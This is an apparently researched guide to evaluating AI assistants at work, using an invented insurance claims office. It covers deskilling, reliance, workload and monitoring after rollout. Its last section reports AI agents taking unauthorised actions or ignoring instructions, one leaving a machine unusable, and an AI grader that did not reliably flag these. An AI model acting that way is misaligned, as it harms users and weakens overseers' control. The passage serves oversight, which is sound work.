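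The researchers followed eight master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris, who were also doing professional work, such as internships in law firms or research assistance. The study ran for seven months from September 2024. Because people often hide or play down their AI use at work, the group met in a studio away from their workplaces. The researchers collected 30 hours of meetings, eight hours of interviews, 400 pages of notes and 600 conversations with language models.

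"Configuration work" is their name for the effort of making a general-purpose system fit a particular job. They describe four consequences:

- *Discretization*: people had to break their work into pieces that the model could handle. A law intern found that what felt like one task had to become several.
- *Cluttering*: writing prompts and checking answers added small chores. None of the eight enjoyed it.
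- *Attunement*: people adjusted their habits and expectations to the model's limits. They came to see it as something like an intern who never learns, but some also found it reassuring. One asked it for scripts before phone calls, which she rarely used but which calmed her nerves.
- *Desaturation*: work lost some of its variety and satisfaction. One participant had not found certain tasks boring until he began doing them with a model, and said "the way we use it creates the boredom."

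Few employers would list boredom as a possible harm, and no measure of speed or accuracy would detect it. That is a strong reason to study daily practice, but not a reason to stop estimating impact. A sample of eight students early in their careers can't show how common boredom is or whether it makes people leave, and keeping notes about AI for seven months may have made the students more critical of it. Alcaras and Ricci do not expect every worker to experience all four consequences. An employer could use their findings to decide what to ask staff, then compare the answers of those who have the system with the answers of those who don't.

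### Start with the changes, or withhold the goals

Evaluators can organise their observation notes using *outcome harvesting*, which works backwards from observed changes to their causes. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012), in *Outcome Harvesting*, divide the method into six steps. The evaluator first agrees with the users of the findings on what they need to know, then drafts descriptions of changes from documents and other sources, stating who changed what, when and where, and how the project contributed. The evaluator revises these descriptions with the people who helped bring the changes about, and someone independent who knows about the changes confirms or disputes them. Finally, the evaluator analyses the results and helps the users of the findings decide what to do. In 2011, three evaluators collected 653 such changes from 61 organisations funded by a United Nations trust fund on violence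 against women.

The method can establish a plausible link but not the size of an effect. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* also warns that it captures only changes the informants know about, so a claims handler could not report a customer who silently gave up. People are less likely to recall and report harmful changes, and Wilson-Grau and Britt advise asking about these explicitly. They don't count a change in attitude unless behaviour has changed too. That rule is unsuitable for a workplace because it would leave out a handler who is exhausted but still decides 14 claims a day.

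An evaluator who knows that the target is faster work will tend to look at speed. Goal-free evaluation tries to prevent this by keeping the goals from the evaluator. Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Who Needs Goals?*, tried it on a one-day course in which occupational therapy students taught summer-camp staff to help campers eat, dress and move. Thirteen other students, randomly split into two teams, evaluated the course. Only one team knew the course's goals, and the students' lecturer screened the information that reached the other team.

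The two teams came to similar conclusions. One trainer thought the goal-free team had been more comprehensive because it noted how flexibly the trainers handled something unplanned. Of the 26 trainers who later discussed the reports, 14 preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one. Some had complained that the goal-free report dwelt on minor details. The test was weak because students evaluated only a single day's training, but the result supports using a goal-free evaluator to supplement a goal-based one rather than replace it. This is also the usual practice. In *What, How, and Why?* (Youker, 2019), 11 of the 12 goal-free evaluations supplemented goal-based work.

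### Two weeks in the invented claims office

Suppose half the teams in the invented office have had the assistant for six weeks, long enough to form habits. The insurer assigns two observers, one of whom knows the project well. The other comes from a different department and has not heard about the 15% target or seen the list of harms. A colleague removes any mention of the target or the list from documents this observer receives. The second observer may still guess that the assistant is supposed to save time. Youker suggests treating a goal learned by accident like any other possible result.

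| Working days | What the observers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the rules to staff; choose people and recent claims |
| 2–7 | Mornings: each shadows one person for up to four hours, then interviews them for 30 minutes. Afternoons: each spends 90 minutes going through three recent claims with a different handler |
| 8 | Compare their separate notes and describe each change |
| 9 | Check the changes against the logs and with people in other teams |
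| 10 | Let participants correct the descriptions; choose one or two changes to measure |

The observers therefore shadow 12 people. Six are handlers with the assistant: two keen users, two sceptics and two recruits. Two are handlers without it, for comparison. The others are two members of the complaints team, one member of the phone team and one team manager. In the afternoons, the observers see 12 more handlers who have the assistant. For each handler, they choose three claims: an ordinary one, one decided unusually fast and one that came back.

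The interviews and claim reviews take 24 hours of staff time, enough to decide about 48 of the 33,600 claims that the office decides in two weeks. If one in ten assistant users has a particular workaround and is willing to reveal it, the observers have an 85% chance of meeting at least one of them among the 18 people they see. If the share is only one in 50, the chance is 30%.

The observers ask open questions and leave the listed harms until last, so as not to suggest answers:

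- What do you do now that you didn't do before the assistant arrived, and what have you stopped doing?
- Who used to do this part of the work?
- When did you last ignore a draft, and what did you do instead?
- What would you tell a new colleague that the training leaves out?
- How do you feel at the end of the day, compared with before?
- What has improved that nobody planned?

Handlers will answer honestly only if their answers can't hurt them. The insurer should promise in writing, before the first day, that nobody will use the observers' notes or the logs they consult to judge performance or discipline anyone. Taking part should be voluntary, and managers should not learn who declined. The observers should keep names out of their notes and report to someone outside the handlers' chain of command. They should describe a practice only if they have found it in at least three teams, since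 colleagues could easily identify a single handler. They should also tell handlers in advance that, as an exception, they will have a claim corrected if they see a customer wrongly refused, but will not name the handler.

Even with these promises, people may check drafts more carefully while someone is watching. The observers can check for this by comparing how long each handler spent on drafts that morning with their usual time.

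### Turn a surprise into a measure

On the third day, an observer in the invented office sees a handler open a claim that has no draft from the assistant, read it for four minutes and return it to the shared queue. The handler explains that claims without a draft are slow and that somebody else will take them. Handlers in two other teams do the same, an effect nobody had put on the list.

The observers report that since the launch, some handlers in at least three teams have started returning claims that have no draft instead of deciding them. The assistant may contribute to this by showing which claims will be slow. If the office records handling time only for the person who finally decides a claim, the four minutes are left out of the figures and the assistant looks faster than it is.

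A measure needs an exact definition, which here could be the share of claims that a handler opens and returns at least once before anyone decides them, excluding returns due to illness or a conflict of interest. The queue software already records returns, so the office can calculate a baseline from before the launch. The observers also write down their prediction that returns have risen more in teams with the assistant and mostly involve claims without a draft.

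They test this on the next two weeks of claims, because the claims that led them to the idea can't independently test it. Suppose returns have risen from 3% to 6% in the teams with the assistant and from 3% to 4% in the others. The estimated effect is two percentage points, or about 34 extra returns a day among the 1,680 claims handled by the teams with the assistant. This may be an underestimate, because some returned claims go to teams without the assistant, which may then return more claims themselves.

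At four minutes each, 34 returns waste just over two hours a day. The delay to customers could matter much more, so the office should compare how long returned claims wait with how long similar claims waited before the launch. It should also check who eventually decides the returned claims. If they reach experienced handlers who make fewer mistakes, returning claims may be a useful way to share out difficult work, and the office could make the practice official with a limit on how long any claim may wait.

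## Measure workload, skill and reliance over time

Two weeks of observation can reveal a new habit, but not effects that build up over months. Workers may gradually grow more tired, check the AI system's advice less or forget how to do the job without it, while speed and output still look good. To detect these changes, an evaluator has to repeat the same measurements on workers with and without the system, starting before launch and continuing for at least a year.

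### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, published in 1988. After a task, people spend a couple of minutes rating its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how hard they worked, how frustrated they felt and how well they think they did. Researchers have tested it in many kinds of work, so it is a safer choice than questions a manager makes up.

Its main weakness is that people judge effort against what they are used to. If the quota in the invented claims office rose gradually from 14 claims a day to 17, a handler might rate the effort of 17 claims in December the same as that of 14 in January. Ratings of single tasks can also miss the strain of a whole day, as the Berkeley study showed, so the evaluator should ask about both.

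Software logs can show when people start and finish, whether they work through lunch, and how often they switch between tasks, without relying on anyone's memory. But they don't measure effort, and the counts are easy to misread. A handler who switches between a draft and the file eight times is probably checking the draft, while one who switches between eight different claims is probably being interrupted. The office should therefore count switches between claims rather than between windows.

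Evaluations need a separate question about fatigue. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers and used "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents.

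The 14% is hard to interpret. The question was whether people had *ever* felt this way, so one bad afternoon counts the same as months of exhaustion. The definition also includes the cause, so respondents had to decide whether AI or something else had tired them. And because the survey ran only once, it can't show whether overseeing AI causes fatigue or whether people in demanding jobs simply get more AI tools to oversee. The same problem affects a chart in Isarta's *Brain Fry*. On a five-point scale, workers' agreement that AI had made them more productive averaged 3.3 for those with one tool, 4.1 for those with three and 3.7 for those with four or more. Each average comes from different workers, so the chart does not show that taking away a fourth tool would help anyone.

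Bedard and colleagues found lower burnout scores when AI replaced routine tasks, but no such difference in mental fatigue. An employer that relied on an annual burnout survey might therefore report an improvement while its staff were still mentally fatigued each day.

### Reliance

A worker using an AI system can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Evaluators need to measure how often each happens, because the overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of either. In the invented office, careful handlers catch about 80 of each day's 100 wrong drafts, and hurried ones catch 30. If both accept every correct draft, the careful handlers accept 97.6% of all drafts and the hurried ones 99.1%. A manager would hardly notice that difference, but the hurried handlers let through 70% of the wrong drafts, compared with 20% for the careful ones.

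Calculating these rates requires knowing which drafts were wrong. A second handler can recheck claims to find real errors, but 300 rechecked claims would include only about nine wrong drafts. The second handler will also sometimes be mistaken.

The office could instead plant wrong drafts and use software to stop them before they reach a customer. Planting one a week for each handler would give 40 per team in four weeks. If a team accepted 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to rank teams. For 12 teams combined, it would be about 4 points. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and handlers who know about them will probably check more carefully. The insurer should still tell staff about the practice and promise not to use the results against anyone, because planting errors secretly would make people less willing to report real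 problems.

Medical research has examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI system's suggestions were wrong. Wrong advice also misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works, so training may not be enough. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently missed most of the possible gain, perhaps because they rejected good answers or never asked the right questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs.

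Asking workers how much they rely on AI is a poor substitute for these tests. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), another review, describes features designed to slow people down before they accept a recommendation. These features reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the version that led to more over-reliance.

Workers also have a reason to understate their AI use. In experiments described by Reif (2024), observers thought that people who had help from AI were lazier and less competent than people who had other help. In one experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard and predicted what others would think of them. In another, 1,203 people judged employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. A third, with 1,746 participants, examined managers' hiring decisions. PsyPost's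 *People who use AI may pay a social price* counts four experiments and more than 4,400 participants in all. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that managers who did not use AI themselves could act on such assumptions and decline to hire AI users.

Workers can be judged less competent for using AI even when the work is the same. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed its writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a meta-analysis of 13 studies by Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, that found the same pattern among managers. Most of these judgements were about strangers, and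 attitudes may soften as AI use becomes ordinary.

The experiments suggest that evaluators should not use supervisors' ratings to measure skill. If ratings fall after launch, the work may be worse, or supervisors may be marking down employees they know have the assistant. Assessors should mark work without knowing how it was produced. The penalty may also be a side-effect of introducing the assistant, which an employer can check by comparing promotions among users and non-users of similar ability.

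### What workers can do unaided

*Deskilling* is the loss of a worker's ability to do a task without the AI system. An *unaided test* detects it directly by measuring how well people perform with the system switched off.

Some recent experiments suggest that using AI can impair people's later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but afterwards they did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to AI conditioning people to expect immediate answers, so that they miss the experience of working through difficulty. The randomised trials are good evidence that AI caused these effects, but they provide little evidence about whether years of practice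 would protect an experienced professional.

A three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, reported in *When AI performs, what remains?*, is closer to office work. AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. This doesn't show that the juniors lost skill, but a firm would have been wrong to take their better drafts as a sign that they were learning faster.

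*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of an AI system in a cancer service with five sites. The system, which the paper calls RadPlan, drafts radiotherapy plans. Forty-two staff took part in 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions spent thinking aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly.

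Some staff were still uneasy. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out how to deliver the dose, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without RadPlan, and they did, but took longer than they used to.

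This is weak evidence of deskilling. The exercise was informal, very few people did it, and the researchers give no earlier timings for comparison. They had also added a feature during the year to curb over-reliance, so they were no longer studying the original system. The study is more useful as a source of early warning signs, such as how many alternatives people consider, which an employer can count long before anyone fails a test.

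Two members of staff had found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. The other ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest won a coffee. A claims office could easily turn this bet into a measure by having handlers note their decisions before opening the draft. The office would then learn what each handler would have done alone and whether the draft changed that decision.

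### The colonoscopy dispute

The most detailed argument about deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous growths called adenomas. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these examinations without AI with those from the three months before the centres introduced it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

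Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

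Several other things could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. If those patients replaced people who would have come for screening, the doctors may have been no busier, but their patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The reason for referral is missing for 37% of the examinations, so the researchers could not fully adjust for this.

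The results with AI switched on fit that explanation. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients would lower the rate with or without AI, but so would deskilling that the AI system only partly made up for. The study's data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

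Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Chance may also have played a part, since the two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had begun with a lucky few months. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have searched less carefully when the system was off. The difference matters to an employer because a reminder might correct a lapse of attention, while restoring a lost skill takes practice.

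If the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real, it also casts doubt on trials of AI. Comparing only the later examinations would show rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent gain of about 3 percentage points, but the same doctors had achieved 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. An office that randomises AI drafts claim by claim runs the same risk.

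A Norwegian trial then tested what happens after AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is slightly different from the Polish study's measure.

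| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of lasting gain or loss, since neither group's results after they had AI differed significantly from those before. They suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

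But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. These doctors were also still learning, and by then had on average almost two years more practice than at the start of the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

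A Japanese study complicates the idea of a temporary effect. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half the examination rooms of one centre for three years, so doctors worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been better at the start improved. If alternating between the two were enough to make doctors careless, their detection rate without AI should have fallen here too, unless three years of extra experience made up for it.

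The *Endoscopy* editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the Japanese result reassuring, but noted that developers of the AI system had been on the study team. It also mistakenly described the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were experienced.

In February 2026 the journal published a challenge by Henry and East (2026), *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noted that the Japanese group without AI had higher rates of the most serious findings. The rate of high-grade adenomas, those closest to cancer, was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and the rates of invasive cancer were 1.8% and 0.7% respectively. Henry and East suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. This would be a different harm from deskilling, and the overall detection rate would not show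 it.

The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small: 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, against 72 and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a marker elsewhere on the screen would be unlikely to make a doctor overlook them. The team thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some unrecorded way.

The counts weaken the challenge further. Dividing them by the percentages gives about 1,700 growths without AI and 2,400 with it, so the percentages appear to be shares of all growths found. Finding more small growths would lower those shares even if doctors missed nothing. The two groups, of 2,356 patients each, had almost the same number of high-grade adenomas, but the gap in cancers remains. If each cancer was in a different patient, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, compared with the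 0.1% that the published figure implies. That justifies another study, but it is not good evidence that AI makes doctors miss cancer.

Both sides of the dispute have drawn more from the three studies than they support. Unaided detection fell in the Polish centres, but the cause is unknown. No one has shown a lasting loss of skill or ruled out a moderate one. None of the studies included doctors who never used AI over the same period, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating when they replied to critics in a December 2025 exchange of letters that included van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues. Employers have good reason to test for deskilling, but not to assume that it will happen.

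### An unaided test for the invented claims office

The insurer can avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy studies by drawing lots to choose which 12 teams get the assistant and which 12 work without it for the first year. All 240 handlers take an unaided test before launch, then after three, six and twelve months, and every six months after that.

Each test takes one morning. A handler decides seven past claims, four ordinary and three difficult, at the usual 30 minutes each. Three senior handlers have already agreed on the right answers. The insurer prepares several versions of the test and gives each version to equal numbers in both groups, so that an unusually hard version can't make the assistant look harmful. It also records how long each claim takes and how often a handler gives up or asks for help, since Liu's results suggest that persistence may decline as well as accuracy. One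 round uses 840 hours of staff time, or half a day's work for the whole office.

Suppose handlers get 80% of the claims right before launch, and each group decides 840 test claims per round. Answers from the same handler tend to be similar, and a correlation of 0.1 between them reduces each group's effective sample to 525. The difference between the groups then has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Shared habits within teams would widen that margin somewhat.

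The insurer must decide in advance how large a gap should trigger practice without the assistant. If it waits for a gap of 5 points, it will act by mistake in only about 2% of rounds, but it will miss a true 5-point loss half the time. If it acts at 3 points, it will catch that loss about 79% of the time but act by mistake in about 11% of rounds. The lower trigger makes sense because the practice takes little time. If each handler decides claims unaided for one morning a week, that covers seven of their 70 weekly claims and gives up a tenth of the time the assistant saves.

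| Result | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Handlers with the assistant score at least 3 points below the comparison group | Starts weekly unaided mornings for all of them and tests again after three months |
| Scores are level, but handlers with the assistant are at least 10% slower or give up more often | Starts the same practice, using mainly difficult claims |
| Both groups' scores fall by a similar amount | Looks for another cause, such as new policy rules |
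| A recruit scores below the pre-launch average for handlers with one year's service | Tests the recruit again on more claims, and has them work without the assistant if the result is the same |

The test can't be used to judge individuals on one morning's work. A handler whose true rate is 80% has about a 15% chance of getting four or fewer of the seven right, so around 36 competent people in the office would do that badly by chance. Recruits need particular attention because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. There will be too few of them for a precise comparison between groups, so the table compares them with a fixed standard.

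People also try harder in a test than in their ordinary work. If the Polish doctors lost attention rather than skill, a formal test might not have detected the decline. The insurer can measure everyday performance by withholding the draft from a random 2% of real claims in the teams with the assistant, about 34 a day, and having a second handler recheck a sample. It would recheck ordinary claims from the other teams in the same way. The software would have to stop handlers from sending the claims without drafts back to the queue, as some had started to do.

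After the first year, the insurer may want to give everyone the assistant, which would leave no comparison group. It can still compare later scores with those from before launch if it keeps some test claims secret and reuses them. As policy rules change, the old claims will become less suitable, so this comparison will get weaker each year.

### When a lost skill is no loss

A manager might object that nobody needs to be good at a job the assistant now does, just as people gave up mental arithmetic for calculators without much harm. Van de Sande and colleagues make a version of this argument about colonoscopy. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give their attention to something else, a process they call skill reallocation. They consider this unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need if the tool is absent,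 degraded or misleading.

The argument is sound if the tool gives better results than people did before, is nearly always available, and produces output that people can check without the old skill. People must also not need that skill to learn something else. A spelling checker in an office meets all these conditions.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection during colonoscopy, whatever the doctor's skill, in a study of more than 334,000 examinations of US veterans. HMP Global Learning Network describes a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% earlier. If AI were the cause, patients would have little reason to care how well their doctor could manage without it. But much else may have changed between the two periods, and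 *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. In Polish centres that adopted AI, detection with it was no better than before it was introduced.

In the invented claims office, whether a loss of skill is acceptable depends on the skill. Handlers can probably become slower writers without much harm, but they need to stay good at deciding claims because they use that skill to check the drafts. A handler who can no longer tell a valid claim from an invalid one can't catch a wrongful refusal, however much time the office allows for checking.

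An outage would also expose the loss. Suppose managers have filled the freed time with extra claims, and the office now decides about 3,950 a day. The assistant then fails for a week, and handlers who used to need 30 minutes for a claim without it now need 36. They can decide only 2,800 a day, which leaves a backlog of more than 5,700 claims by Friday. If they had kept their old speed, the backlog would be about 3,000. The insurer could reasonably accept that risk if its customers can wait a week for a decision, but a hospital might not be able to accept a similar delay.

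Workers have their own interest in keeping their skills, which the employer's calculation leaves out. Some of the radiotherapy staff feared becoming "button-pushers", and a claims handler who can decide claims only with one insurer's AI assistant will find it harder to get a job with another insurer. An employer that decides not to maintain a skill should tell the workers who have it, so they can choose whether to maintain it themselves.

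## Keep checking after the rollout

Workers lose skill over months, but a supplier can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight. The screen may look the same even though the pilot's results came from a model that is no longer in use. The UK government warns that some AI systems improve or degrade over time. It advises departments to keep evaluating medium- and long-term results after a full rollout, and to use quick methods to check the immediate effects of each change.

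### Why a good pilot result expires

A more accurate model can do more harm. In the invented claims office, 3% of drafts are wrong, but careful handlers let only about 20 wrong drafts a day reach customers. Suppose the supplier releases a model that gets only 2% of drafts wrong, or about 67 a day. If its mistakes are more plausible and handlers catch only half of them, about 34 a day would reach customers, even though the supplier's accuracy figures would show an improvement.

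The work around the model changes too. A storm brings unusual claims, or the insurer rewrites its policies. The pilot's users may have been volunteers, while later users include new recruits and people who never wanted the assistant. Handlers come to rely on the drafts, and managers raise the quota. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that the same medical model can have very different consequences depending on staffing, users' expertise and how it presents its alerts. A change in any of these can justify a fresh evaluation even if the model hasn't changed.

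| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or someone edits its instructions | Drafts for past claims with agreed answers; then wrong decisions in real claims |
| The assistant gets a new task, type of claim or permission | The list of possible harms; the baseline for that task |
| A new group starts using it | How often they accept wrong drafts; how well they work without it |
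| Managers raise quotas, cut staff or change bonuses | Time spent checking; workload; wrong refusals |
| Laws or policy terms change | Whether drafts follow the new rules |
| A measure crosses its limit, or someone reports a severe harm | The individual cases behind it |

The insurer should match the amount of checking to the size of the change. After a small edit to the instructions, someone can run a fixed set of past claims through the assistant and compare the drafts with the agreed answers. If the assistant starts approving payments, the insurer needs a new list of harms, a new baseline and preferably a new comparison group. No single event marks growing reliance on the assistant, so the insurer should also repeat the evaluation once a year, alongside its unaided tests. Its contract should require the supplier to announce updates, and running the fixed set every week would help catch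 unannounced ones.

### A routine that people can keep up

The routine has to be easy enough to continue after the project team has moved on. In the invented office, software could report five measures each week: handling time, the share of claims reopened, the share of drafts that handlers correct, document requests per claim, and calls to the phone team. Kirchhoff and colleagues also recommend tracking the model's version and how often each group of users overrides the model. If reopenings jump in March and nobody recorded the versions, an evaluator can't tell whether the rise began with February's update.

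These figures don't show whether a decision was right. To check that, a second handler could decide 100 randomly chosen refusals a week without seeing the first decision. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50 hours, about 4% of the 1,260 hours the assistant should free each week. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a week's sample will contain only two wrong refusals on average, which is too few to judge a trend. The 1,300 refusals rechecked in a quarter would give the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. The insurer may also want to recheck very large claims, or drafts that someone approved in seconds. It should count these separately, because including risky cases would make the overall error rate look too high.

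Staff will notice problems that neither the figures nor the sample covers. A button beside each draft would let handlers report them in a few seconds, and the phone and complaints teams need a way to report them too. Staff should be able to report problems without their manager seeing their name. The number of reports is a poor measure of harm, since a fall could mean the assistant has improved or that people have given up reporting.

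People will stop reporting problems if nobody answers. One named person, with a deputy, should reply to every report within, say, two working days and have the authority to switch the assistant off. After a serious mistake, that person saves the logs, has the customer's claim corrected and looks for other customers with the same problem. The incident report should record what the assistant drafted, what the handler did with the draft and which version was running. If managers agree on harm limits before launch, this person won't have to negotiate with them over every alarm.

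### Work a control chart

A *control chart* plots a measure over time, with limits that show how far it normally strays by chance. The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for factory production. Suppose the invented office decides 1,000 burst-pipe claims a week and normally reopens 4% of them. By convention, the limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average:

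4% ± 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4% ± 1.9 percentage points

The upper limit is therefore about 5.9%, and a week crosses it if customers bring back 59 or more of that week's decisions. If nothing has changed, that should happen by chance only about once in eight years, so any week that crosses the limit is worth investigating.

If the true rate rises to 6%, about 57% of weeks will cross the chart's upper limit, but there is still an 18% chance that two weeks in a row will not. The chart is much worse at detecting a rise to 5%, the harm limit in the earlier example. Only about 11% of weeks would cross the upper limit, so the first alarm would take nine weeks on average. Combining four weeks of claims into one point lowers the upper limit to 4.9%. Each combined point then has about a 57% chance of detecting the rise to 5%, compared with a 38% chance that at least one of four weekly points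 would.

Charting all 16,800 of the office's weekly claims together would bring the upper limit down to about 4.5%. But if the rate rose only for burst-pipe claims, from 4% to 6%, the office's overall rate would rise by just 0.12 points. A separate chart for each main type of claim would be more likely to catch this.

The office should also investigate a rate below the lower limit of 2.1%. Decisions may have improved, or customers may be finding it harder to complain. The formula assumes that claims are independent and that the underlying rate is steady. If the rates in several weeks before the launch fall outside the limits, the office should instead base the limits on the actual spread of its weekly figures.

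### Signals that arrive before the 60 days are up

Customers have 60 days to come back, so the office can't complete the data point for a week's decisions until nearly ten weeks after that week began. By then, a fault that raised the rate to 6% would have led to about 190 extra claims that customers will eventually return.

One shortcut is to chart only the claims that come back within 14 days. Suppose these are normally 1.2% of all claims and the fault raises them to 1.8%. The counts are so small that they would cross the limit in only about 14% of weeks. On average, the first alarm would come about nine weeks after the fault began, compared with about ten for the full count. Because the shortcut gains so little, the office needs to watch the work itself.

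| Signal | When the office has it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each draft; share of drafts corrected | Same day | Less checking, or better drafts |
| Document requests per claim; claims returned to the queue | Same day | A fault in the assistant, or harder claims |
| Calls about decisions | Within days | Wrong or confusing decisions, or a new letter template |
| Wrong refusals in the rechecked sample | Within a week | More wrong decisions reaching customers |

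For example, handlers might normally correct 10% of burst-pipe drafts. If that share fell to 5%, the weekly figure would almost certainly drop below its lower limit of 7.2%. The drop could mean either that the drafts have improved or that the handlers have stopped checking. A second handler could find out which within days by rechecking some of the uncorrected drafts. The 60-day rate later confirms whether customers were affected.

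### Monitor what AI agents do

Unlike an assistant that drafts a letter for a person to send, an AI agent can send the letter or change a customer's record before anyone looks, so reviewing a sample of finished work is not enough. For every action, the employer's software should record the time, the model's version, who set the task, which permission the agent used, what changed and whether a person approved it. It should also record blocked attempts, because repeated attempts to open a restricted file are a warning sign even if they all fail. The systems the agent acts on should create these records, since the agent's own log may be incomplete or wrong.

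*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and employers should keep for investigators. In one case it describes, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. To explain such a case, an investigator needs to know which commands the agent ran and in what order. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and this can help identify the cause, although it does not always reflect what produced the action.

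Unwanted actions can go unnoticed for months, even at a company that builds agents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its AI models failed to follow instructions or took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI took months to notice them or make them public. In one case, a second AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the problem. Employers should therefore not rely solely on another AI system to read the action log. Some of the incidents happened in OpenAI's own tests, and the list does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company has also begun to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

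Nobody can read thousands of routine log entries, so the employer should sample them and set immediate alerts for a few events, such as the first use of any permission, a sudden jump in activity and anything that staff can't undo. Every few months, someone should also compare the permissions the agent has used with those it holds. If the invented assistant can change customers' bank details but has never needed to, the insurer should withdraw that permission.

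### What the EU's AI Act will require

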